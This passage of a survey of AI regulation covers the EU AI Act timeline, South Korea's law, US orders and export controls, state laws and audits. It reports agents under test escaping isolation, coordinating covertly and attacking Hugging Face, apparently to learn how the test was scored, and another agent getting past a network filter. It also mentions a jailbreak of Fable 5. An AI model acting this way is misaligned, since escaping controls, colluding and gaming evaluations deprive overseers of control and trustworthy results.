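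Chinese courts do not have to follow the Hangzhou judgment, and its reasoning fits chatbots better than agents. A person can check a chatbot's claim about a university before acting on it, but has no such chance when an agent deletes a company's files, so a judge could find it harder to accept that the agent's output is not dangerous.

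## 2025 to 2026: General AI laws take effect in the EU and South Korea

While Chinese agencies wrote separate rules for labels, companions and agents, the EU phased in its single AI law. Most of the Act was due to apply by August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline, postponed the largest part of the Act.

| Date | What applies from then |
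|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on unacceptable practices such as social scoring |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties; transparency rules for chatbots, deepfakes and generated content |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on systems that make non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material; machine-readable marks for generative systems that were on sale before August 2026 |
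| 2 August 2027 | General-purpose duties for models that were on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for uses such as hiring, credit and policing (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (originally 2 August 2027) |

The Omnibus also added the ban on intimate images. According to the law firm William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), a provider breaks the ban by selling a system made to produce such images, or one that can easily and predictably produce them and lacks safeguards that reliably prevent it. An image editor sold for holiday photos is therefore illegal if users can readily make it undress the people in a picture. Forbidding this in the terms of use would probably not be enough.

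### Why the high-risk duties moved

The Commission wanted the harmonised standards, which turn the Act's general requirements into test methods, by April 2025. The standards organisations CEN and CENELEC missed that date and released their first draft written for the Act for public comment on 30 October. Each member state had to set up market surveillance authorities and notify the Commission of a single contact point by 2 August 2025. Only eight of the 27 had notified a contact point by March 2026, according to a European Parliament briefing cited by Yicai.

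In November 2025, the Commission proposed starting the high-risk duties a few months after it confirmed that the standards were ready, or on set final dates at the latest. Parliament and the Council kept only the final dates. This gives companies a date to plan for, but the duties will start in December 2027 even if some standards are still missing.

The main argument for delay is that it avoids wasted work. Without a standard, the seller of a CV-screening tool would have had to invent its own tests for representative data and appropriate accuracy, defend them to an authority that might not yet exist, and perhaps redo them when the official method appeared. Large companies could handle this work more easily than small ones. Enforcement would also have been uneven, because some countries would have had trained inspectors to handle complaints while others had no one.

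Opponents reply that the delay rewards slow work on the standards, since companies help to write them and their industry has now gained more time. Firms that prepared for 2026 paid for compliance that their competitors can put off. A tool that scores 50,000 job applications a month will process another 800,000 in the extra sixteen months without the Act's checks, although privacy and anti-discrimination law still apply. The delay also means that more products may never have to meet the duties, because the Act covers most high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin only if their design later changes significantly.

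Some delay was hard to avoid, because an outside assessor cannot check a medical device against a method that nobody has agreed on. But the delay also covers duties that need no technical standard, such as an employer's duty to tell applicants that software is scoring them. The EU could have kept that duty on its original date.

### Progress on the standards

The draft that reached public comment in October 2025 was prEN 18286, a proposed European standard on quality management. It turns the list of procedures in Article 17 into requirements that an auditor can check. The international AI management standard, ISO/IEC 42001, lets a company set its own objectives for AI, whereas prEN 18286 starts from the Act's aim of protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. For the CV tool, an auditor would check both that staff follow the company's procedures and that those procedures keep the product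 within the law.

The draft quality management standard gives no presumption of compliance with the EU AI Act. A final, officially cited version would give one, but only for quality management. Separate drafts cover risk management, data, bias and cybersecurity. To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 that drafts that pass their public enquiry could skip the usual final vote. But skipping it removes the last chance for charities and small firms, which already struggle to follow the committees, to contest a late change.

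China has been active in writing international standards, some of which become European ones. On 24 November 2026 SAMR, China's regulator for markets and standards, announced at a press conference that the EU had adopted a data-quality standard developed under Chinese leadership, according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa. The standard, Part 4 of an international series on data quality for analytics and machine learning, describes a process framework. The newspaper says it will be an important technical basis for assessing conformity with EU requirements. The claim of adoption comes from SAMR itself, and Xinhua's report on the same press conference does not mention it.

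In this kind of adoption, CEN and CENELEC normally give an international text the status of a European standard. National standards bodies must then publish it and withdraw any national standard that conflicts with it. European companies and auditors would work with steps and terms that Chinese experts helped to choose. A Chinese supplier that already follows them would find it easier to answer a European customer's questions about its data.

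Chinese experts led the drafting of the standard, but national bodies from many countries, including European ones, voted on the text. It is a process framework that tells an organisation how to plan, measure and improve the quality of its data, and it contains nothing like the 5 percent limit on "illegal or unhealthy" content in China's chatbot standard. Adopting it does not bring Chinese law into Europe or mean that the EU accepts Chinese test results. Adoption gives a presumption of compliance with the AI Act only if the Commission also cites the standard. The framework alone could hardly satisfy the Act's data requirements, because those concern the datasets themselves.

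Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026) divides SAMR's total into 29 general standards, on subjects such as data governance and trustworthiness, and 49 for sectors such as smart cities and manufacturing. The total is a poor measure of influence, since it counts a text on water management the same as one that defines terms for the whole field. SAMR also announced a proposed guideline on the risks of generative AI, written with several other countries, which still has to win votes. SAMR called it the first international standards proposal on governing the technology.

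### The code of practice

The EU had no standards in place for general-purpose models, so it used a code of practice instead. Independent experts drafted the code, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Signing is voluntary. A company that signs can use the code to show that it meets its legal duties, while one that does not sign must show this in another way.

The chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models. The Commission's guidelines generally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, as PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* explains. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, for which the Act's threshold is a hundred times higher. A provider following it works through these steps:

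1. It writes a safety framework that sets out its methods and defines, in advance, levels of risk that it would not accept.
2. It identifies the risks of the particular model. Four are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people.
3. It tests the model, works out how harm could come about, and estimates how likely and how severe it would be.
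4. It compares the result with the levels set in the framework and leaves a margin for error.
5. If the risk is too high, it adds safeguards and assesses the model again, or holds back or withdraws the model.
6. It sends the AI Office a report that explains why the remaining risk is acceptable, and repeats the work when the model or its use changes.

The chapter also calls for independent outside evaluators, with exceptions, for example when a provider has searched for qualified ones and found none.

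Each provider still defines the risk it will accept, as with the frameworks that companies promised at the Seoul summit. The code improves on those promises because an official receives the provider's reasoning and can reject it, and because providers have an underlying legal duty enforceable by fines.

Deadlines for reporting a serious incident depend on the harm and run from the moment the provider learns that its model was involved:

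| Harm | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The first report can be short. Updates follow at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report is due within 60 days after that.

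OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral are among the code's signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. The first list of signatories, published that August, included no major Chinese developer, though Chinese companies that offer models in the EU have the same legal duties.

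### What the AI Office can do

The duties for general-purpose models applied for a year before anyone could enforce them, and during that year the AI Office relied on cooperation. *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* (Bertuzzi, 2026) quotes an official who found some smaller providers forthcoming but larger ones hesitant to share information, including the required summary of their training data.

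Since 2 August 2026 the Office has been able to act in four ways:

- **Request information.** Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, the Office may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the information wanted and a deadline.
- **Evaluate the model.** If the information is not enough, or if the Office's scientific panel warns of a systemic risk, officials or experts they appoint can demand access and run their own tests.
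- **Demand changes.** The Commission can ask a provider to comply, to add safeguards, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
- **Fine.** The maximum is the same as for breaches of the high-risk duties, which for a large company means 3 percent of worldwide turnover. The Commission can also fine a provider that ignores a request or refuses access.

Unlike China's filing of chatbots, none of these powers amounts to approval before launch.

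The Office has also opened channels for outsiders to report violations. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes an anonymous inbox for whistleblowers and a complaints route for companies that build on someone else's model. The public complaint form is not anonymous and does not cover the duties for general-purpose models, so an ordinary user who suspects a model is dangerous has no formal route of their own.

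### Requests, and no fine so far

The Office first used its powers in late August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the first requests for information to 29 August, while *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, dates them to 24 August. The Office sent one set of requests to developers of some of the most advanced models, asking about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor a model after release. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that had neither published the summary of their training data nor joined the Office's informal talks. The Commission did not name the companies, but Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that Chinese companies were among the recipients.

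Incidents at the companies soon became more pressing. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Brando Benifei, who had led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission then acknowledged that OpenAI had never filed a required report on an earlier incident in May, when its models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a library of software packages. This was the first known failure of the reporting system, which OpenAI had promised to use when it signed the code.

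In October the Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information about the attacks because it found the documents they had provided voluntarily insufficient, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) summarises this account without independent confirmation. On 4 December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the answers. At that point the Commission had announced no fine and no order to restrict a model under these rules.

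Two days earlier, when the ban on intimate images took effect, the Commission had asked Apple, Google and Meta about apps that undress people in photographs. It acted under the Digital Services Act, a separate law on online platforms, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

Four months is too short to judge enforcement by fines, since EU investigations often take years. The Office's capacity is a better reason to doubt enforcement. It had about 125 staff in October 2026, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, and their work ranges from copyright summaries to cyberattacks. A panel of 60 independent experts advises them. The EU's access to models can also depend on Washington. Boursorama's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?* (2026)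 reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency negotiated for months before it could test Anthropic's Mythos, whose distribution abroad the US government had restricted. An EU official told AFP that the bloc might hesitate to use its full powers against American firms because Europe depends on their technology.

### Whether the Act reaches a model still in testing

The case against OpenAI and Anthropic may depend on a sentence in Article 2 that exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Four members of the European Parliament, including Benifei, conclude that the Act leaves people unprotected against dangerous experiments. The Commission disagrees. It told Soares that the duties last from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement, and its spokesman Thomas Regnier told AFP that the Act applies from the testing phase if a loss of control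 affects the EU's internal market.

The exemption excludes "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose. A hospital trying out a diagnostic tool fits that definition, but an agent that escaped from an isolated test hardly does. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is product legislation built around placing things on the market, and that applying it to unreleased models raises complex questions of interpretation.

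The Commission's position is strongest for a model that is already on sale in the EU, or that shares its pre-training run with one that is. The provider then has to assess that model's risks, and letting it break out during an internal test is evidence that the assessment was poor. Bloomberg's sources also describe the incidents as a possible failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission's position is much weaker for a model that a company never intends to sell. If a developer used such a model for its own research for a year, the Commission would have to rely mainly on its own reading of the word "lifecycle", which no court has yet ruled on.

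### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's parliament passed a general AI law in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. Its full title refers to both the development of AI and the establishment of trust, and many of its articles promote the industry through research, data centres and support for small firms. The Ministry of Science and ICT is responsible for promoting AI and also enforces the law's duties.

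Those duties are lighter than the EU's and fall into these groups:

- **Transparency.** A company must tell users in advance that a service uses generative or high-impact AI, and label what generative AI produces. A realistic deepfake needs a notice that people will recognise, while a cartoon can carry an invisible watermark.
- **High-impact AI.** In fields such as healthcare, energy, drinking water, hiring and loans, a company must have a plan for managing risks, explain results as far as is technically possible, protect users, arrange human supervision and keep records. The company first decides for itself whether its system is high-impact, and can ask the ministry to confirm.
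- **Safety of the largest models.** If training took at least 10^26 operations, the developer must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, set up a system for responding to accidents and report to the ministry.
- **Foreign companies.** Those above certain sizes must appoint a representative in South Korea.

South Korea's training compute threshold is 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's 10^25. The Korean criteria also require that a model use the most advanced technology and pose a wide risk to people's lives, safety or basic rights. When the law took effect, officials acknowledged that no model in the world met these criteria. The safety duty could therefore apply only to later models, and in practice the law at first regulated labeling and high-impact uses.

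The highest fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), a small sum for a large developer. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least a year, so none is possible before late January 2027, and it opened a help desk for companies. Companies already have to label their output, but they lose little if they don't. The EU had a similar but larger dispute over postponement, and it delayed the high-risk duties themselves, while South Korea delayed only the penalties.

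The law drew early criticism from both small firms and civil society groups. Shortly before it took effect, the Startup Alliance, an industry group, surveyed 101 AI start-ups and found that 98 percent had no system in place for complying with it. Small firms complained that they could not tell which products counted as high-impact. Civil society groups objected that the law mostly protects the "user" of a system. When an employer buys a tool that screens job applicants, the user is the employer, and an applicant the tool rejects has few rights under the law.

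## 2025 to 2026: The United States adds state audit laws to voluntary federal testing

The United States had no general federal AI law while the EU and South Korea were phasing theirs in. The White House spent much of 2025 promoting the AI industry and trying to stop the states from regulating it. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 made 103 recommendations and described the country as racing for global dominance in AI, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026).

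In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. The Senate removed the ban that July by 99 votes to 1. In December President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI rules, and in March 2026 the White House issued recommendations for legislation, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the agencies have to persuade a court that the law conflicts with a federal statute or the Constitution. That is harder without a federal AI statute.

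The administration's attitude changed in the spring of 2026 because models had become much better at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's Mythos caused the most alarm in Washington. The Treasury consulted banks about a response, according to Reuters' *Trump administration to ask US AI firms to voluntarily submit models* (2026).

### The order of 2 June

Trump planned to sign an executive order on advanced models on 21 May and had invited AI executives to the ceremony, but he cancelled it that day, saying he did not want to weaken the country's position against China. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) describes an overnight pressure campaign by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, who reportedly dismissed the draft as "just something doomers wanted". Trump signed a very similar text on 2 June. *Trump signs AI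 executive order after postponement last month* (Washington Technology, 2026) reports that the signed order gives the government 30 days of early access to new models, down from 90 in earlier drafts.

The order, White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up a voluntary procedure:

1. The National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies build a classified benchmark of advanced cyber abilities and set a threshold on it.
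2. A developer can ask the government whether its model, even one still in development, crosses the threshold. The NSA's director decides, and a model that does is a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners.
4. The government and the developer together choose the partners that get early access, so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences.

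Under the text, the 30 days end at the first release to outside partners, although news reports often describe them as a period before public release. If a company planned to give a model to partners on 1 October and to the public on 1 November, officials could be testing it from the beginning of September.

A threshold based on ability can catch small but capable models that the EU's compute threshold misses. But developers can calculate whether they have reached the EU's threshold, while only the government knows the American one. Secrecy keeps attackers from learning which abilities worry the NSA most, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether officials treat two companies' models alike. The benchmark covers only cyber abilities, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but could help someone design a pathogen would not be a covered model.

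The agencies finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that officials would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This limits what agencies can do under the order, but it does not prevent them from using powers they already have under other laws. The Commerce Department used such powers within ten days.

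### Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the department requiring a licence before any foreign national could use two of the company's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The requirement covered foreign nationals abroad, in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. The two are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has safeguards for general use, and Mythos 5, which was available to a smaller group, has some of them lifted. Anthropic switched off both for everyone instead of trying to sort its customers by nationality.

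The letter did not explain the danger. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that officials had learned of a *jailbreak*, a way to get past the safeguards. The technique was essentially to ask Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. By Anthropic's account, it had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. The company argued that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases. The government published no evidence of its own, so outsiders could not judge who was right.

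The department used an "is informed" letter, which lets it tell one company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. According to Just Security, a law and policy journal, the department has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called using them to restrict access to a model unprecedented.

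The letter cited two provisions. One, in the export regulations, concerns military-intelligence uses by users from listed countries, including Russia and China. The other, in the Export Control Reform Act, allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The Harvard Law Review blog essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that the first provision does not match the order, which applied to foreigners from every country and did not say which military uses the models served.

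The essay's main objection is that using a chatbot may not be an export. Under the regulations, giving controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's country, but only if the technology is released to them. A customer who types a question into Fable 5 gets an answer but never sees the model's weights, architecture or code. The department has also classified cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

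The department's best reply is *distillation*, in which a foreign laboratory asks a model a very large number of questions and uses the answers to train its own, and so can extract some of the technology. The essay counters that the regulations do not treat handing over the version of an ordinary program that a computer runs as a deemed export, even though an engineer can work backwards from it to something like the source code. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was less sceptical and considered the authority plausible but the facts murky.

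The objection is strong for ordinary customers but weak for employees who handle the weights, because the weights are the technology itself. The department could probably have defended a narrower order. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenged the broad order, but the department withdrew the order a week later, which left the department's authority largely unsettled.

On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models after Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks and to cooperate with the government, according to DW. With a single letter, the federal government had taken a commercial product off the market worldwide for more than two weeks. Few regulators anywhere have acted as quickly, but Anthropic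 had no published criteria to meet and no hearing beforehand. The company supports a power to block unsafe models, provided that Congress creates it by statute and the process is transparent and based on technical facts.

### GPT-5.6 and the argument about licensing

Before GPT-5.6 went on sale, two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, asked OpenAI to limit the model to a small group of partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. The preview began on 26 June with about 20 partners. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026).

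OpenAI complied but said this should not become the long-term default. In OpenAI's own tests, the strongest version, Sol, had not reached the company's critical threshold for cyber abilities, so the government's request went further than OpenAI's safety policy required.

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, ran more tests, and OpenAI released the model to everyone on 9 July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described this as a green light, but a White House official objected that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models.

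The official was correct about the law, but OpenAI had seen the Commerce Department shut down a competitor's models two weeks earlier, which gave weight to a request from the same administration. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, quote Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton business school, who called the government's approach a "backdoor licensing regime". Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, made a similar criticism. Such a regime has no published test and no appeal, so a government could use it to favour some companies over others.

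One advantage of the improvised approach was that officials had no statute to apply, so they could respond to a new ability within days and drop the restrictions once they were satisfied. China's chatbot filing is slower but more predictable, because a provider can read the standard and score its model's answers against it before applying.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

From 11 to 13 July, starting two days after GPT-5.6 went on general release, agents that OpenAI was testing for cyber abilities broke out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried it out.

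OpenAI let two outside groups, the model-testing nonprofit METR and the safety laboratory Redwood Research, review what had happened. METR's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be separate had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, which seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test's scoring worked, and less at stealing the answers.

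An outsider could hardly have reached those findings without the agents' messages to each other. METR had no legal right to see them, so it could examine only what OpenAI allowed. The review is a good example of what independent experts can contribute after an accident, and it came more than six weeks after the attack began.

The pauses that followed were also OpenAI's own decisions. In August it announced a two-week halt to part of its training, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September an agent in another run got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then said it would pause other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards. In June the government had restricted models because of what users might do with them, but the federal testing procedure had no step for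 a model that caused harm during a developer's own test.

### What the state laws require

California and New York had meanwhile passed laws for the largest developers:

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; the main duties apply above $500 million in yearly revenue | Developers above the same compute and revenue thresholds |
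| Safety plan | Published framework, reviewed every year, and a report with each new model | Published framework |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Within 72 hours |
| Outside audit | None, but the developer must disclose how far outside evaluators took part | None |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
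| Who enforces it | The attorney general; the state emergency office receives the reports | The attorney general; a new office in the financial regulator oversees developers |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own published framework, but it does not set a level of safety that a model must reach. A company that promises to test for biological misuse before each release and then skips the test can be fined. A company can rewrite its framework as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its promise to pause would have been lawful on those terms.

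Unlike China's 2023 measures, California's SB 53 covers companies' internal use of their own models. A large developer must regularly send the state's emergency office a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risks from that use. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

The duty to report incidents is narrow. SB 53 defines a critical safety incident as, roughly, any of the following: theft of or tampering with a model's weights that leads to death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt or over $1 billion in damage; a loss of control that causes death or injury; or a model deceiving its developer to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows increased catastrophic risk. An attack like the one on Hugging Face, with no one hurt, could qualify only under the fourth category.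 The agents were in a test at the time, but it was a test of hacking skills, so lawyers could argue either way about whether the law covers this kind of near miss, which is the kind an emergency office most needs to hear about.

A developer with $20 billion in revenue would face a penalty of at most $1 million per violation in California, while the EU could fine it up to $600 million.

Neither law requires an audit. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to hire an outside auditor every year, and legislators removed an audit clause from SB 53 before passing it. Illinois's SB 315 requires the largest developers to have outside audits. These audits give the state an independent check on whether a company followed its published plans, which the plans themselves and incident reports cannot provide.

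Two California bills introduced in February 2025 focused on auditors and did not require developers to publish a plan or report incidents. AB 1405 proposed requiring AI auditors to enrol with a state agency from 2027 and avoid conflicts of interest, and allowing the public to file complaints of misconduct against them. SB 813 proposed that the attorney general approve private bodies to certify developers. Certification would have been voluntary, and a certified developer whose model hurt someone could have used the certificate as a defence in court.

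### The White House accord

On 29 September the federal government adopted outside audits as well, in the form of a promise. Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to four layers of control, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes:

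1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical threats, and ensure that models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

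The last phrase of the first item seems to respond to the events of July. The structure resembles financial control in a listed company, with internal audit, an outside auditor and an audit committee. A listed company's outside auditor, however, works to a common standard, and one regulator inspects its work. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not establish a common government-appointed auditor or specify a testing method. The companies are to develop standards among themselves.

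"Voluntary" here means that no official can fine a company for missing a step or order it to take one. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the result as continued self-regulation. A company that publicly claims to have an independent auditor when it has none could still face a case for deceiving consumers under ordinary trade law, and its board would find it awkward to explain an unfilled post after an accident. According to the text, it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later.

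The accord had no timetable for its first two months. On 3 December officials and the companies met and set the first dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for monitoring its models. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum standards for its controls, and a board committee will "aim" to have met to review compliance.

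These dates are close, so it should soon be clear whether the companies are serious. The auditor arrives a month before the minimum standards are due, so it may begin without knowing what to check against. A committee that meets in January will probably have an audit plan but no findings.

### Whether mandated audits work

New York City has already tried to make companies commission audits of their algorithms. In July 2023 it began enforcing Local Law 144, which covers employers that use automated tools to screen job applicants or employees up for promotion. These employers must have an independent auditor check the tool for bias every year, publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool.

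Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators search for these documents as a job seeker might. Among 391 employers, the students found 18 audit reports (under 5 percent) and 13 notices to candidates. The 373 employers for which they found no audit report did not necessarily break the law, because it covers only tools that play a substantial part in a decision, and each employer judges for itself whether its tool does. Some had no such tool, some may have decided that theirs did not count, and others may have ignored the law or held back a bad result, but outsiders cannot tell which employers fall into which group.

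The state comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible department had received two complaints in two years. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one possible violation, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 at the same companies. Most of the staff's test calls to the city's hotline about these tools did not reach the right office. Relying on complaints could hardly have worked, because applicants rejected by a tool usually don't know it exists.

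A law for frontier developers avoids some of these problems. Coverage depends on training compute and revenue, so a company cannot easily argue that it is exempt, and a regulator overseeing only a handful of companies will notice a missing report. The audits themselves raise harder problems of access, independence, standards and liability.

Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 people involved in New York City's audit system for *Auditing Work* and heard that auditors struggled to get even simple data from employers and software vendors. A frontier audit needs much more, including model versions without safeguards, records of internal use and logs from training and tests. If a developer makes 10,000 training and test runs in a year and agents escape from ten of them, an auditor who may read the logs of 50 runs chosen at random has only about a 5 percent chance of seeing an escape. The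 auditor has to be able to search all the logs to find the problem, but a company will resist that because the logs contain its most valuable secrets.

Auditors struggle to be independent when the companies they audit choose and pay them. The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire their own environmental auditors, and many auditors reported emissions just below the legal limit whatever the true level was. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which some factories were assigned auditors at random, a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, and others rechecked a sample of their readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then cut their pollution. The White House accord has none of these three features.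 A state could add them to an audit law at little cost, though few organisations can test frontier models and some of them already work for the developers. AB 1405's rules on conflicts of interest addressed only part of the problem, because an auditor with no other ties to a company still wants to be hired again.

An auditor also needs a standard to audit against. Local Law 144 measures bias with an *impact ratio*. If a tool passes 20 percent of male applicants and 15 percent of female ones, the women's ratio is 15 divided by 20, or 0.75. But the law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.4 has complied. For frontier models, many areas lack even a measure. An auditor can verify that a company ran the tests in its framework, but there is no agreed way to establish that a model will not escape its controls. No one knows enough to certify that a model is safe, but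 audits of procedure are feasible now and worth having. After July, for example, an auditor could have asked whether OpenAI's monitoring would detect a thousand supposedly isolated agents communicating with each other.

How careful an auditor is depends on its liability. If auditors pay nothing for negligence, the most lenient firm will win the most customers. If they must pay for any disaster involving a model they reviewed, insurers will refuse to cover them and no one will take the work. A middle course makes auditors liable for tests they did badly or falsely claimed to have done, and leaves the developer responsible for the model. SB 813 would have made careful audits more important by letting developers use a certificate as a defence in court. An injured person might then have lost a case because a private certifier had been too lenient, so the state would have needed to supervise certifiers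 closely, with the expertise and staff that New York City's department lacked.

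## 2026: China moves to control the release and export of frontier models

Two developments worried Beijing in the spring of 2026. American models, above all Anthropic's Mythos, had become good at finding software flaws, and Chinese companies could not count on having access to these models for defence. Chinese developers were also catching up, and most of the leading ones publish their models' weights, so anyone, including attackers, might soon be able to download a Chinese model with the same skills.

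By July the gap between Chinese and American models was narrow enough to cause a dispute. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and claimed world-class results, and the United States accused the company of distilling American models. China's Commerce Ministry rejected the accusation and argued that distillation was common in both countries, according to CSET's translation of its reply, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*.

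The State Council had already signalled a response on 29 June, when Premier Li Qiang chaired an executive meeting that called for better rules on science and technology ethics, testing and certification, and for tiered oversight. Trivium China's *State Council signals AI safety testing regime* (2026) concluded that Beijing was "getting ready to gate model releases". A weaker reading is also possible, because certification can mean a voluntary quality mark, and TC260's frameworks had already proposed grading risks. Such meetings instruct ministries and place no duties on companies. In July, Reuters reported talks on limiting overseas access to Chinese models.

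### Z.ai delays its weights

In mid-August Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, launched GLM-5.3 but said it had chosen to wait two weeks before publishing the weights because the model was so capable at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. In the meantime, customers could use the model through Z.ai's own service, where the company could still refuse requests.

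Z.ai had built GLM-5.3 by training its predecessor further, partly on tasks that rewarded it for finding flaws. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports Z.ai's own test results. On CyberGym, where a model must find and confirm flaws in source code, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent, slightly above Anthropic's Mythos 5. On ExploitBench, which tests attacks on hardened software, it scored 54.4 percent, compared with 24.4 percent for its predecessor and 78 percent for Mythos 5. The gain over its predecessor was larger than Z.ai had intended.

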